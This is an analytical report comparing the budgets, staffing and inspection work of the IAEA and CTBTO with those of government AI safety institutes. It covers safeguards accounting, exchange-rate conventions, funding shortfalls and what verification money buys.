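# Budgets, staff and equipment of the IAEA and CTBTO compared with those of AI safety institutes

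## What the nuclear and AI bodies do, and how to read their budgets

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) are international bodies in Vienna. The IAEA inspects civil nuclear material to confirm that no state diverts it to weapons. The CTBTO runs a worldwide network of instruments that detect nuclear explosions. AI safety institutes are much newer government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Governments began setting them up in 2023, and most are far smaller than either nuclear body. Comparing their budgets takes care because the institutes do different work from the nuclear bodies and each body counts its money differently.

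### Origins and purposes

Di Sario (2026), in *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*, traces the agency to the "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, in which US President Dwight Eisenhower argued before the UN General Assembly for an independent international nuclear agency. The IAEA opened in 1957 to send inspectors to check that civil nuclear programs were not feeding weapons programs, and to promote peaceful uses such as power generation and cancer treatment. It answers to its 180 member states, which meet in a General Conference and set what each must pay. Its inspections, measurements and monitoring are called IAEA safeguards, and they are only part of the agency's work. In the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), nuclear verification takes 39% of the operating budget and the rest goes to reactor technology, safety, medicine, farming, administration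 and aid to developing countries, so the whole agency's budget is the wrong figure to compare with an AI institute's.

The CTBTO grew out of a treaty that bans all nuclear explosions. The treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, and the signatories set up the Commission on 19 November of that year to prepare for it to take effect. It has not yet done so because nine of the 44 named states that must ratify it have not, including the United States, Russia and China. The Commission is therefore the forerunner of an organization that does not yet exist, though it is commonly called the CTBTO. Its members are the 187 signatory states, which direct policy through a plenary body, while a secretariat in Vienna does the technical work. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its two main activities are getting the treaty's verification system ready to operate and persuading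 the remaining states to sign and ratify. The core of the system is the International Monitoring System (IMS), a planned network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories.

The AI institutes have no founding treaty. Each answers to the government that created it, or in the EU's case to the European Commission, whereas the IAEA and CTBTO answer to nearly all the world's states. Britain launched the first institute in November 2023, around the time of its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and the United States announced its own the same month. The UK institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025 and the AI Security Institute since, is a research organization inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading AI systems before and after release, tells policymakers what the systems can do, and funds research into making them safer. The US center is in the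 Department of Commerce and has changed its name twice, to CAISI and then in 2026 to CAISSI. The EU's AI Office, which dates from 2024, is part of the Commission. Unlike the others, it also enforces a law.

### Verification and model evaluation

Verification means an outside body checks whether a party is keeping a commitment. Model evaluation means testing an AI model to find out what it can do and how well its safeguards hold. The two are easy to confuse because both involve experts taking measurements.

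Verification under the test-ban treaty, for example, serves to answer one yes-or-no question set in advance by the treaty, which is whether a state has broken the ban. If a state that had signed the treaty set off a nuclear device underground, seismic stations in several countries would register the shock and send their readings over a closed communications network to the International Data Centre in Vienna, where the secretariat would work out the time and location. Because an earthquake or a large chemical blast can also shake the ground, other stations sample the air for radioactive xenon, a gas that may escape from an underground nuclear explosion. The Centre passes the data and its analysis to the member states, which judge whether the state broke the treaty. The CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) lists further means that they will have once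 the treaty is in force, including a process of consultation and clarification and, as a last resort, an on-site inspection. The sole purpose of an inspection is to establish whether a nuclear explosion took place and to gather facts that might identify the violator.

An example of model evaluation is testing how much AI systems can assist with cyber attacks, one of the questions on the UK institute's research list. In a typical test, a company gives the testers access to a model before release. The testers set it hacking tasks of rising difficulty and record how many it completes and how much help it needs. They also try to get past the safeguards that should make the model refuse such requests, and note how much effort that takes. The results describe the model, and a high score may alarm the government and lead the company to strengthen its safeguards. It does not show that anyone has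 broken a promise, since nobody promised a particular score.

The instruments alone do not determine whether a body is doing verification or evaluation. Tsunami warning centers also use data from the CTBTO's stations, but not for verification. An evaluation could become one step in verification if a developer had made a binding commitment to withhold any model able to carry out a certain attack. Besides the test score, the checkers would then need to know, for instance, that the company later released the same model they had tested and was not using a stronger one elsewhere. The looser term "AI oversight" covers both activities, and the institutes' share of it is currently mostly evaluation.

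### Kinds of money

A regular budget is money that member states must pay each year according to an agreed scale. It is the steadiest income an international body has, though some of it arrives late. By the end of 2025, the CTBTO had collected about 84% of what its members owed for that year. The IAEA and CTBTO both have 2026 budgets at zero nominal growth, which means the cash figure is the same as the year before and buys less if prices rise. The IAEA had proposed a rise of 3.8% a year to keep pace with costs, but its members refused, which cut €51.0 million from the proposal for 2026 and 2027 combined.

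Extrabudgetary contributions are voluntary. States or other donors give them on top of states' dues, often for a stated purpose, and may stop. The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, puts the EU's voluntary contributions to the CTBTO at more than €36 million since 2006. The IAEA gives its "total resources" for 2026 as €759 million, but about a quarter of that, €187.6 million, is listed as "unfunded", meaning that the agency still has to find donors for those activities. The total therefore includes both dues that states are obliged to pay and donations that the agency may never receive.

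Most budget totals leave out in-kind contributions, which are equipment, staff or services given in place of money. The CTBTO's *Voluntary Contributions* (2025) mentions data-quality software from Norwegian and French institutes, a French xenon detector on loan, and experts provided free of charge. A larger omission is the cost of running the auxiliary seismic stations, which make up 120 of the monitoring network's 321 planned stations. Host countries bear that cost, sometimes with help from donors. The CTBTO's regular budget covers only authenticating and transmitting these stations' data, so it understates the network's total cost.

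The main in-kind resource for AI bodies is compute, the computing power used to train, run or test models. The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year, plus priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. Leaving out the computing facilities understates the institute's resources. Adding the full £1.5 billion would be a worse mistake, because the machines will last for years and other researchers also use them. A better figure to add would be the market price of the computing time the institute uses in a year.

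Capital spending raises a similar difficulty because it buys buildings and equipment that last for years. Between 1997 and 2025 the CTBTO put $557.57 million, around 18% of its total resources, into a fund for installing and upgrading stations. Its 2026 budget pays mainly to run and renew a network built with earlier budgets, so an organization starting from nothing could not have the same network for the same annual sum. Spending in a given year also differs from that year's budget. In 2025 the CTBTO spent $158.0 million, of which $23.5 million came from the capital fund and $11.9 million from multi-year funds.

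Governments often announce pledges as single sums covering several years, which makes them look large beside annual budgets. The IAEA's total of €1,513 million for 2026–2027 covers two years. The EU's €36 million for the CTBTO comes to less than €2 million a year. The UK institute's £66 million is annual, but its "more than £15 million" in research grants has no stated period, so it cannot be included in a yearly comparison. Budget years also differ. The Vienna bodies use the calendar year, while the British government's budget year runs from April to March and the US government's from October to September.

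The UK institute's £66 million is one year's cash and excludes computers, while the IAEA's €759 million includes donations it hopes to receive, building works and cancer clinics, so comparing the two directly would be misleading. A fair comparison uses annual figures for the same function and states what kind of money each includes. Where the kinds differ and no adjustment is possible, the figures should be given separately and not added up.

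### Exchange rates

Dollar figures from here on use exchange rates from July 2025, the month the IAEA published its 2026 budget. The euro rate is the one the CTBTO applied from 15 July 2025, $1 = €0.856, or about $1.17 per euro. The other rates, except the Indian rupee's, come from the official list for 9 July 2025 in EUR-Lex's *Euro exchange rates* (2025), converted from euros to dollars. At these rates, the pound is worth about $1.36. The rupee rate is for 1 July 2026, from the ECB's *Euro Foreign Exchange Reference Rates* (2026).

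| Currency | Units per US dollar | Date of rate |
|---|---|---|
| Euro | 0.856 | 15 July 2025 |
| Pound sterling | 0.736 | 9 July 2025 |
| Japanese yen | 146.7 | 9 July 2025 |
| South Korean won | 1,377 | 9 July 2025 |
| Singapore dollar | 1.281 | 9 July 2025 |
| Canadian dollar | 1.370 | 9 July 2025 |
| Australian dollar | 1.533 | 9 July 2025 |
| Chinese yuan | 7.180 | 9 July 2025 |
| Indian rupee | 95.2 | 1 July 2026 |

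The IAEA draws up its budget on the convention that one euro equals one dollar. Its operating budget for nuclear verification in 2026 is €171.4 million, which is about $200 million at $1 = €0.856, rather than the $171 million a reader would get by mistaking the convention for a market rate.

IAEA members pay part of their contributions in dollars. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) sets the safeguards share for 2026, including a small capital item, at €145.96 million plus $26.46 million. Converting the euro part and adding the dollar part gives $197 million, which is close enough to the simpler sum that "about $200 million" describes both.

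The CTBTO uses the same convention for its annual budget. Its web page *The Organization* gives the 2026 budget as $139.31 million without mentioning euros, but that figure is $80.6 million and €58.7 million added one to one. At the July 2025 exchange rate, the budget is worth about $149 million. The CTBTO does not use this convention consistently. Its 2025 background document gives that year's budget at one to one, but in the same paragraph converts the organization's total resources since 1997 at €0.856 to the dollar.

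Exchange rates have changed since then. Knauth (2026), in the German news report *Währung*, gives the European Central Bank's reference rates for 4 December 2026, which put the euro at $1.0801 and the pound at just under $1.30. At that euro rate, the IAEA's €171.4 million would be $185 million. The dollar figure changed although nothing about the inspections did, so a difference of less than about a tenth between a euro budget and a dollar budget deserves little weight.

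### The inference

Readers might argue from these budgets that AI oversight is too small because it gets less money than nuclear verification.

The first step rests on the accounts of the IAEA and CTBTO. The second depends a good deal on what is counted. The UK institute has about $90 million a year, less than half of what the IAEA spends on verification, but it is one country's institute, while the IAEA draws on 180 members. One could also add all the institutes together, or count only the staff and money that go into testing models. The conclusion also requires a premise that people seldom state, that the amount spent on checking nuclear promises is a fair measure of what checking AI would require. "Too small" is also ambiguous, since a body may have enough money and still lack skilled staff, computers, or the right to see what it needs to see.

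## IAEA safeguards: budget, staff and who pays

IAEA members contribute about €171 million ($200 million) a year to run the agency's safeguards. The agency estimates that the work requires considerably more and seeks the difference from donors. Its members froze the budget for 2026 while the amount of nuclear material under inspection kept growing. In June 2026 the agency had only enough cash to operate until mid-August, because many members had not paid their dues.

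### Safeguards within the agency's budget

The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, about $516 million. Of this, €436.1 million is for operations and €6.0 million goes into a fund for major investments such as buildings and equipment. Safeguards fall under Nuclear Verification, one of the agency's six programs. That program gets €171.4 million for operations and €1.0 million for capital. Its operating budget is four times that of the program for nuclear safety and security.

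Of the verification budget, €150.1 million goes to carrying out safeguards, €4.5 million to management and coordination, and €3.2 million to what the agency calls "other verification activities". Another €13.5 million covers the program's share of services that the agency's departments use in common.

These figures leave out most of the agency's overhead, which it budgets separately as a €94.6 million program for policy, management and administration. Dividing that sum among the other five programs in proportion to their operating budgets would add about €47 million to the cost of verification, bringing it to €219 million ($256 million). The higher figure is a better guide to what a free-standing inspectorate would cost, since it would need its own finance and personnel offices, but €171.4 million is the better measure of spending on verification itself.

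### What donors add

For verification in 2026, the agency lists another €40.2 million of operating costs and €11.1 million of capital costs that it can meet only with donor money. These bring the total to €223.7 million (about $261 million), which is an estimate of what the work requires. Nearly a quarter of that was unfunded when the agency published the budget.

| Nuclear Verification, € million | 2026 | 2027 (preliminary) |
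|---|---|---|
| Operations, regular budget | 171.4 | 171.4 |
| Capital, regular budget | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Operations, unfunded | 40.2 | 34.9 |
| Capital, unfunded | 11.1 | 6.8 |
| Total requirement | 223.7 | 214.2 |

The IAEA wants donors to cover 92% of verification's capital needs and 19% of its operating costs in 2026. If donations fell short, the agency would still pay most of the staff from its regular budget, but it would probably have to postpone investments.

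Nuclear security, the protection of nuclear material from theft and sabotage, depends on donors much more heavily than safeguards do. It gets €7.3 million from the regular budget and needs another €43.0 million, or 85% of the total, from other sources. In a statement to the agency's budget committee in May, the EU (2026) called this work "overly reliant on extra-budgetary funding". The EU did not make this complaint about safeguards, but it expected them to need more money.

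The amount donors give for safeguards is harder to establish. *The Agency's Financial Statements for 2024* (IAEA, 2025) reports a total verification cost of €214.1 million that year, including €164.4 million in regular-budget spending. The difference of almost €50 million probably overstates what donors paid, because the two figures follow different accounting rules. The total includes depreciation of equipment and staff benefits that the agency has promised but not yet paid, while the regular-budget figure is closer to a count of cash spent.

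The total for verification was 8% higher than in 2023, when it was €198.3 million. Part of that rise comes from accounting, because in 2023 the agency made its health insurance for retired staff less generous, which lowered that year's recorded staff costs by €20.5 million across all programs.

Voluntary money varies more from year to year than dues do. Across the whole agency, voluntary cash contributions fell by 11% in 2024, from €280.3 million to €248.4 million, while revenue from dues rose by 2%. The largest drop was in money for assistance to Ukraine, which fell by €23.2 million. Much of the voluntary total pays for technical aid to developing countries, so it is a poor measure of donations for safeguards. The fall still shows the risk of hiring permanent staff with donated money, and the agency increased its number of donor-funded posts in 2024.

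*Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources*, a September 2026 opinion article from nuclear-news, warns that reliance on donations can weaken the agency's neutrality and give donors disproportionate influence over its priorities. This is a serious concern for safeguards because a donor may have a strong interest in which countries the agency examines most closely. But voluntary money also lets a willing state pay for urgent work when other members refuse to raise everyone's dues. The same article says the agency came to rely more on donations partly because frozen budgets could not cover demanding new inspections in Iraq and Iran.

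### Staff and salaries

Salaries and benefits make up €324.1 million, or 74%, of the IAEA's operating budget for 2026. The Director General, Rafael Grossi, keeps this share below a 75% ceiling. Shared services at the Vienna headquarters account for another 8%, and travel and equipment for about 4% each. These figures cover the whole agency, and the shares for safeguards may differ because inspectors travel often and use a lot of equipment. If staff also made up 74% of the verification budget, they would cost about €127 million a year.

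The nuclear-news article mentions "some 800 highly trained IAEA inspectors". That number is unofficial and probably includes analysts, technicians and managers who rarely or never inspect anything. One reason to think so is that the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). That would be fewer than four for each of 800 inspectors, although some visits take several people and last for days.

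Judging by the salary figures, 800 is probably a rough total for everyone who works on safeguards rather than a count of inspectors, whose number is unclear. Dividing the €127 million in salaries by 800 gives about €159,000 each, a plausible average for international staff if it includes pensions, insurance and allowances. The true staff total may be higher because donors pay for some posts.

The annual budget also leaves out part of the cost of employing people. The agency pays for its former officials' health insurance from the regular budget as bills arrive, and has set no money aside for future bills. At the end of 2023, it estimated the future cost of this commitment at €409 million, nearly as much as a year's regular budget. The estimate fell by €29 million in 2024, mainly because the agency changed financial assumptions such as the discount rate, which converts future costs into today's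 money.

### Zero growth

For decades, the IAEA and the rest of the UN system have been under pressure to hold down their budgets. According to the nuclear-news article, the main Western contributors began consulting in the 1960s, as the Geneva Group, to restrain the costs of international organizations whose membership was growing quickly. In the 1980s the group began to impose zero real growth, which allows a budget to rise only as fast as prices. Later it moved to the stricter rule of zero nominal growth. The article is by a critic, who mainly objects that the group applied one rule to every organization, whatever its work.

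Members have sometimes made exceptions. After inflation rose sharply, they approved a revised 2023 budget that made up for part of the loss. The operating budget then grew for two more years before the freeze.

| Year | Operating regular budget, € million | Change from year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 419.3 | |
| 2024 | 430.0 | +2.6% |
| 2025 | 435.8 | +1.4% |
| 2026 | 436.1 | +0.1% |
| 2027 (preliminary) | 436.1 | 0.0% |

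The table uses the agency's one-to-one exchange rate, so currency movements do not affect it. The rise in 2025 was smaller than the European Central Bank's 2% inflation target. The tiny rise in 2026 comes from moving €0.3 million out of the capital budget, which left the overall total unchanged.

To calculate the 3.8% yearly price adjustment that its members refused, the IAEA added a correction factor to forecast euro area inflation, as it has done since its 2020–2021 budget. The correction was 1.8%, so forecast inflation made up only about two points of the 3.8%. The correction presumably makes up for past price rises that earlier forecasts missed. A member could therefore argue that 3.8% exaggerates how fast costs will rise. The agency could reply that without the correction it would never be compensated for those past increases.

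With the adjustment, verification would have had about €178 million for operations in 2026 and €185 million in 2027. Under the freeze, it gets €171.4 million each year, about €20 million less over the two years. If its costs rise by 3.8% a year, the 2027 budget will buy about 7% less than the 2025 budget did.

Most of the money goes to staff, so the agency has few easy ways to absorb such a loss. It follows UN pay rules, and increases under those rules helped raise its staff costs in 2024. A 3.8% rise in salaries across the agency in one year would cost another €12.3 million. If the budget were frozen, the agency would have to cut the €112 million it spends on everything else by 11%, or leave posts empty.

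The IAEA identified €4.4 million of efficiencies for 2026 and 2027 combined, less than a tenth of the €51.0 million that the zero-growth freeze removed. Supporters of zero growth can argue that it forces an organization to find such savings.

The agency's draft budget for 2027, which members discussed in May 2026, would continue the freeze and keep verification at €171.4 million. The G-77 and China (2026), a bloc of developing countries, pointed out that omitting the price adjustment for a second year would mean another reduction of 3.8%. The EU warned that repeated freezes would eventually harm the agency's programs but was prepared to support the draft "in the spirit of consensus". This suggests that because members want consensus, those who oppose an increase can hold the budget down even when many others think the agency needs more.

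The freeze comes as the agency's work is expanding. In the foreword to the budget, Grossi wrote that the agency was already safeguarding a record amount of nuclear material and a record number of facilities. He expected rapid growth to continue because of commitments to triple nuclear power capacity in the coming decades. The agency cannot simply decline to inspect new plants, because its safeguards agreements with states are legally binding. Costs need not rise in proportion to the amount of material, since a full storage hall may take little more work to check than a half-empty one, but new facilities are more likely to add to the workload. Massimo Aparo, who heads the safeguards department, told the agency's symposium in November 2026 that it was working more closely with industry and regulators to design nuclear technologies with safeguards in mind, Xinhua reported. That could make future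 plants cheaper to inspect, but it does little for those already running.

### Who pays

Members' dues provide €439.0 million of the €442.1 million regular budget for 2026, and nearly all the rest is interest. The General Conference sets each member's share using the principles that the United Nations uses for its own budget, so the largest economies pay the most.

According to nuclear-news, the United States and China together account for 45% of the budget, or roughly $250 million in dues. Applying 45% to the dues for 2026 gives a slightly lower figure, about €198 million ($231 million), which is more than the operating budget for verification. The same article reports that both countries have increasingly failed to pay on time, whereas Japan, South Korea and Australia pay in full and on schedule. The EU told the agency's board in November 2025 that all EU member states had paid in full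 for that year and every earlier one (EU, 2025).

### Late payment and the cash shortage of 2026

The agency had also run short of cash in 2023, but members responded and its position was much better in 2024, when it collected 97% of that year's dues. At the end of 2024, members' unpaid dues, including those from earlier years, totalled €48.8 million, or 11.5% of the annual assessment.

In 2025 the debt rose to two and a half times that amount. The EU (2026) expressed "strong concern" that €124.2 million, about $145 million, was still unpaid. It described this as nearly a third of the year's dues, but it is about 28% of the budgeted assessment. The sum may also include older debts, as the 2024 figure did. The agency still used 99.8% of its regular budget in 2025, so the missing money did not reduce that year's activities by an equal amount, but it left the agency with less cash for 2026.

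In June 2026 Grossi told the board that the agency had enough money to operate only until mid-August. More than half of the members, including some of those with the largest dues, had not yet paid for the year, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). If the two biggest contributors had paid nothing, dues from the other members would cover about six and a half months of spending, until mid-July, and reserves might add a few weeks, which roughly matches Grossi's date.

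Such a shortage is possible even though the agency ended 2024 with €931.4 million in cash and investments, because much of this money was for other purposes. The agency keeps separate funds for technical cooperation, donor-supported projects and a reserve of reactor fuel, and it cannot freely use them to pay inspectors. The holdings also included €87.5 million of dues for 2025 that some members had paid early. The regular budget's fund had liabilities €124.9 million greater than its assets, mainly because of the promised health insurance.

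The agency responded by looking for savings, including in staff benefits, and by extending its limits on the cost of health insurance for retired staff. The EU supported the search for savings but hoped the insurance measures would not make it harder to recruit and keep staff. Recruiting and keeping staff matters for safeguards because the work requires scarce technical skills.

The agency also proposed to enlarge its working capital fund, a reserve it can use while waiting for dues, to one-twelfth of the regular budget, or about €37 million. EU members backed the proposal in May 2026 but expected discussions on how to carry it out to continue in 2027. A reserve of this size would help when a large payment arrives a few weeks late, but it would have covered less than a third of the €124.2 million outstanding for 2025.

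Some of the delay probably reflects US policy toward international organizations in general. According to the State Department's year-end spending plan for fiscal 2025, Congress provided $1.54 billion of new money for the account that pays US dues to such bodies. A later law canceled $201.8 million of that, and the administration withheld another $521 million that the president had proposed to cancel, which together made up nearly half of the new money. The account covers many organizations, so its totals do not show how much of the IAEA's money the government held back. The United Nations was also short of money. Its Secretary-General warned in May and October 2025 that it would be on a "path to bankruptcy" unless members paid in full and on time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues*.

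The IAEA was still operating after mid-August. Its members met in Vienna in September, and in November it hosted about 1,000 people at its safeguards symposium. But according to the nuclear-news article, its financial crisis was ongoing in September, and the United States and China were still delaying payment. In October, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) described reported limits on US funding for two leading nonproliferation agencies, presumably including the IAEA.

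The agency has little power to make a large member pay. According to nuclear-news, the only penalty is that a member more than two years in arrears loses its vote in the agency's governing bodies. The article argues that this has been enough to prevent long defaults. But the penalty works too slowly to prevent a cash shortage. At their present shares, the United States and China could together fall about €395 million behind, nearly a year's budget for the whole agency, before either lost its vote.

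## IAEA safeguards: what the money buys, and what it cannot buy

IAEA members contribute €171.4 million a year for verification, which pays for accounting, inspections, cameras and laboratory work at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. When a state cooperates, these checks let the agency conclude each year that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. More money would not have solved the agency's problem in Iran. The country has kept inspectors away from its bombed nuclear sites since June 2025, and the agency no longer knows where about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium is.

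### One year at a power reactor

The checks begin with the state's own accounts. In a country with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all of its nuclear material, the operator of a power reactor keeps a record of each fuel assembly, a bundle of fuel rods. The record shows when the assembly arrives, enters the core, moves to the cooling pool or leaves the site. The national authority reports these changes to the IAEA. After the operator's yearly stocktaking, it also sends a list of everything present and a balance for the period, which the agency checks with a simple sum:

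material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

At a reactor the result should be zero, because inspectors can count the numbered assemblies. At a plant that handles plutonium as powder or liquid, the result is almost never zero, because every measurement has some error. If a plant processed 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1%, the error could reach 80 kg, which the agency considers enough for ten bombs. Such plants therefore need frequent and very precise measurement. At Rokkasho in Japan, the IAEA and the Japanese authorities jointly run a laboratory inside a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, according to the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna's *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント* (2026).

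When inspectors visit a reactor for the yearly stocktaking, they compare the operator's records with the state's reports, count the fuel assemblies and read their serial numbers. They also measure some assemblies to check that they are genuine. A gamma-ray detector can confirm the enrichment of fresh fuel, meaning its share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Spent fuel under water gives off a faint glow that a dummy assembly would lack.

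Measuring every item would take too long, so inspectors choose some at random. Suppose a pool holds 400 spent assemblies and someone has replaced two of them with dummies. If inspectors measure n assemblies, their chance of missing both dummies is roughly (1 − n/400)². They would have to measure about 275 assemblies for a 90% chance of finding at least one dummy, but only about 42 for a 20% chance. The lower target takes far less labor, and a 20% risk of exposure may still deter a government.

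Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container or the reactor vessel, and cameras record movements in places such as the pool hall. This evidence that nobody has disturbed the material lets the agency rely on an earlier measurement. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, inspectors may have to measure the material again.

Inspectors also collect samples for laboratories to analyze. At plants that process uranium or plutonium in bulk, they take small amounts of the material to check its composition. They also wipe walls and equipment with cloths to pick up dust, because a few particles can reveal that a plant has enriched uranium further than the state declared.

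Analysts in Vienna combine all this with satellite images and other information to reach a yearly conclusion about the state as a whole. Safeguards rules reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) restrict specific findings about a state to the agency's board and to staff who need them. The agency needs the consent of every state directly concerned to publish more than a summary list of the safeguarded items.

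### Significant quantities and detection times

How often inspectors visit depends mainly on how much material a site holds and how quickly a state could turn it into a weapon. The agency counts material in significant quantities, each of which is roughly enough for one bomb. It also sets a timeliness goal, the period within which it aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity. These are its standard values:

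| Material | One significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Low-enriched uranium has the longest period because a state would have to enrich it much further before using it in a bomb. Spent fuel has a shorter period because it already contains plutonium, although a state would need to separate the plutonium from intensely radioactive waste.

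Under these goals, inspectors visit Iran's power reactor at Bushehr four times a year, including one visit for the full stocktaking. The reactor runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%, according to the Associated Press in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). About 1,670 kg of this fresh fuel contains 75 kg of uranium-235, and inspectors need to check fresh fuel only once a year. But a typical spent assembly from this kind of reactor holds 4 or 5 kg of plutonium, so two of them make a significant quantity, and the three-month goal for spent fuel sets the schedule. In 2026 inspectors visited Bushehr at the start of June and again on 12–15 September, slightly more than three months apart.

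A store of highly enriched uranium would need a check every month. But inspections cost less in states that let the agency see more. Where the agency has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities, it can cut regular visits for spent fuel to one a year, backed by random inspections at short notice.

Significant quantities are a poor guide to the labor involved. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *我が国における令和７年（２０２５年）の保障措置活動の実施結果* (2026), a report on Japan's own safeguards work in 2025, shows how the country's national inspectors divided their time:

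| Type of facility in Japan | Facilities inspected | Person-days of inspection | Person-days per facility | Plutonium held, kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | 55 | 183 | 3.3 | 172,965 |
| Fuel fabrication | 6 | 336 | 56 | None |
| Reprocessing | 3 | 717 | 239 | 30,651 |

The reactors held more than five times as much plutonium as the reprocessing plants but took only a quarter as much inspection time. Reprocessing therefore required about 22 times as much inspection per significant quantity of plutonium, even though Japan was still building one of its reprocessing sites and dismantling the other. Plutonium in fuel assemblies, which inspectors can count, is much easier to check than plutonium in tanks and pipes.

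Japan's total stock of plutonium grew by about 11,400 kg in 2025, equal to some 1,400 significant quantities, partly because the authorities were changing when they count used fuel in cooling pools as spent fuel. Some of the increase was therefore only an accounting change and created little extra work for inspectors.

### The conclusions for 2025

The IAEA published its Safeguards Statement for 2025 in June 2026. As the Nuclear Regulation Authority summarizes it, the agency applied safeguards in 190 states, besides Taiwan, and reached conclusions of very different strength about them:

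| Type of agreement | States | Conclusion for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive, with additional protocol | 75 | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive, with additional protocol | 63 | Declared material stayed in peaceful use; the search for undeclared activities continues |
| Comprehensive only | 32 | Declared material stayed in peaceful use |
| Comprehensive only (Iran) | 1 | As above for sites the 2025 attacks did not affect; no conclusion for material at some that they did |
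| Comprehensive only, with outdated small quantities protocol | 11 | None |
| Voluntary offer (the five recognized nuclear powers) | 5 | Safeguarded material at selected sites stayed in peaceful use, or left safeguards as the agreement allows |
| Agreements for particular items (India, Israel and Pakistan) | 3 | The items covered stayed in peaceful use |

An additional protocol gives the agency more information and wider access, including to places where the state has declared no nuclear material. Inspectors cannot tell from a state's accounts alone what it has left out. In June 2025 the IAEA concluded that three undeclared locations in Iran had been part of a structured nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s. Some of the work used undeclared nuclear material, and the agency could not determine whether that material was still outside safeguards.

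Small quantities protocols excuse states with little or no nuclear material from most checks. The board revised the standard text in 2005, but some states have kept the original, which limits what inspectors can verify. The agency has stopped drawing conclusions for these states, which numbered 11 in the 2025 statement and, by the JAEA's count, 14 a year earlier. A state can adopt the new text through an exchange of letters, so the problem has little to do with the inspection budget.

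According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), fighting and other conditions outside Ukraine's control again prevented the agency from verifying some of the country's declared material. The agency still had enough evidence to conclude that the declared material stayed in peaceful use, but it could not give Ukraine the stronger assurance it gave 75 other states.

### Workload and cost per facility

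In 2024 the IAEA carried out over 3,000 field verifications at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. The number of verifications was similar in 2025. More than 200,000 significant quantities of nuclear material are under safeguards worldwide.

The €171.4 million operating budget works out to about €132,000 ($154,000) for each of 1,300 locations, or about €57,000 ($67,000) for each of 3,000 verifications. These averages include laboratories and analysts in Vienna as well as inspectors' time and travel. They also combine large plants with places that hold only small amounts of material, so neither is a reliable estimate of what a particular inspection costs. Japan's experience suggests that a reprocessing plant can take more than 70 times as much inspection as a reactor.

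The September inspection at Bushehr took four days. If that were typical, 3,000 verifications would take 12,000 days in the field, or 24,000 person-days if inspectors traveled in pairs. Spread across the roughly 800 people who work on safeguards, that is 15 to 30 days each. But if only 300 of them are inspectors, each inspector would spend 40 to 80 days a year in the field, plus time for travel, preparation and reports.

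A tight budget affects how inspectors travel. Grossi's chief of cabinet, Jacek Bylica-Kosmalski, complained to Di Sario about pressure to make inspectors fly for ten hours in economy class and then inspect a nuclear facility. Cheaper flights save money on each trip, but more cameras and remote sensors could make some trips unnecessary.

### Laboratories, cameras and computers

The agency's own laboratories are at Seibersdorf, 35 km from Vienna. Some of them work on peaceful applications such as breeding banana varieties and sterilizing mosquitoes, so the cost of the whole site would exaggerate the cost of safeguards. Two of the laboratories serve the inspectors. One analyzes samples of nuclear material, and the other tests environmental samples, such as dust, for traces of it. In 2015 the agency finished modernizing these two laboratories for about €80 million, nearly half of what it now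 spends on verification operations in a year.

The IAEA also sends samples to approved laboratories in member states, which adds capacity and lets it compare results from different laboratories. Comparison matters because a few particles of dust may lead to an accusation against a government. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority reports that one of these laboratories, a clean laboratory run by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, analyzed 66 environmental samples from around the world for the IAEA in 2025.

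Remote equipment is most useful where people cannot easily go. At the wrecked Fukushima Daiichi plant, cameras and radiation monitors run continuously at reactors 1 to 3 because normal inspection there is difficult. This equipment, together with extra checks designed for the site, enabled Japan to confirm that nobody had removed nuclear material without declaring it. The IAEA and its partners have also developed instruments that take measurements unattended and transmit the data, for use at a new plant at Rokkasho that will make reactor fuel containing plutonium.

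Commercial satellite images can show new buildings, vehicles or damage at a site that inspectors cannot enter, but not how much uranium a container holds or how far a plant has enriched it. Analysts use the images alongside state reports, inspection results and open sources, all of which pass through the department's information system. The agency finished rebuilding that system in 2018 for €41 million. Earlier budgets therefore paid for much of what the inspectors use today, as they did for the CTBTO's stations.

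### What states supply

States do much of the accounting themselves, and the agency would need far more staff if they did not. In Japan in 2025, 2,177 holders of controlled nuclear material submitted 4,958 accounting reports to the national regulator, which passed the required information to the IAEA. Japan's inspectors spent 1,954 person-days on safeguards inspections, about a sixth of the 12,000 days estimated above for the IAEA's field work worldwide. They spent another 164 person-days on other site checks, including visits to verify the design of facilities.

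Japan pays for this work, so the cost does not appear in the IAEA's budget. Some of the work would be necessary anyway, since a government needs to know where its nuclear material is. But it cannot replace the agency's own checks, because the agency is checking whether the state has kept its promise. National accounts of nuclear material give international inspectors something specific to test. For example, a laboratory of Japan's designated inspection body analyzed 169 samples of nuclear material in 2025, compared the results with the operators' declarations, and confirmed with the IAEA that there were no significant differences.

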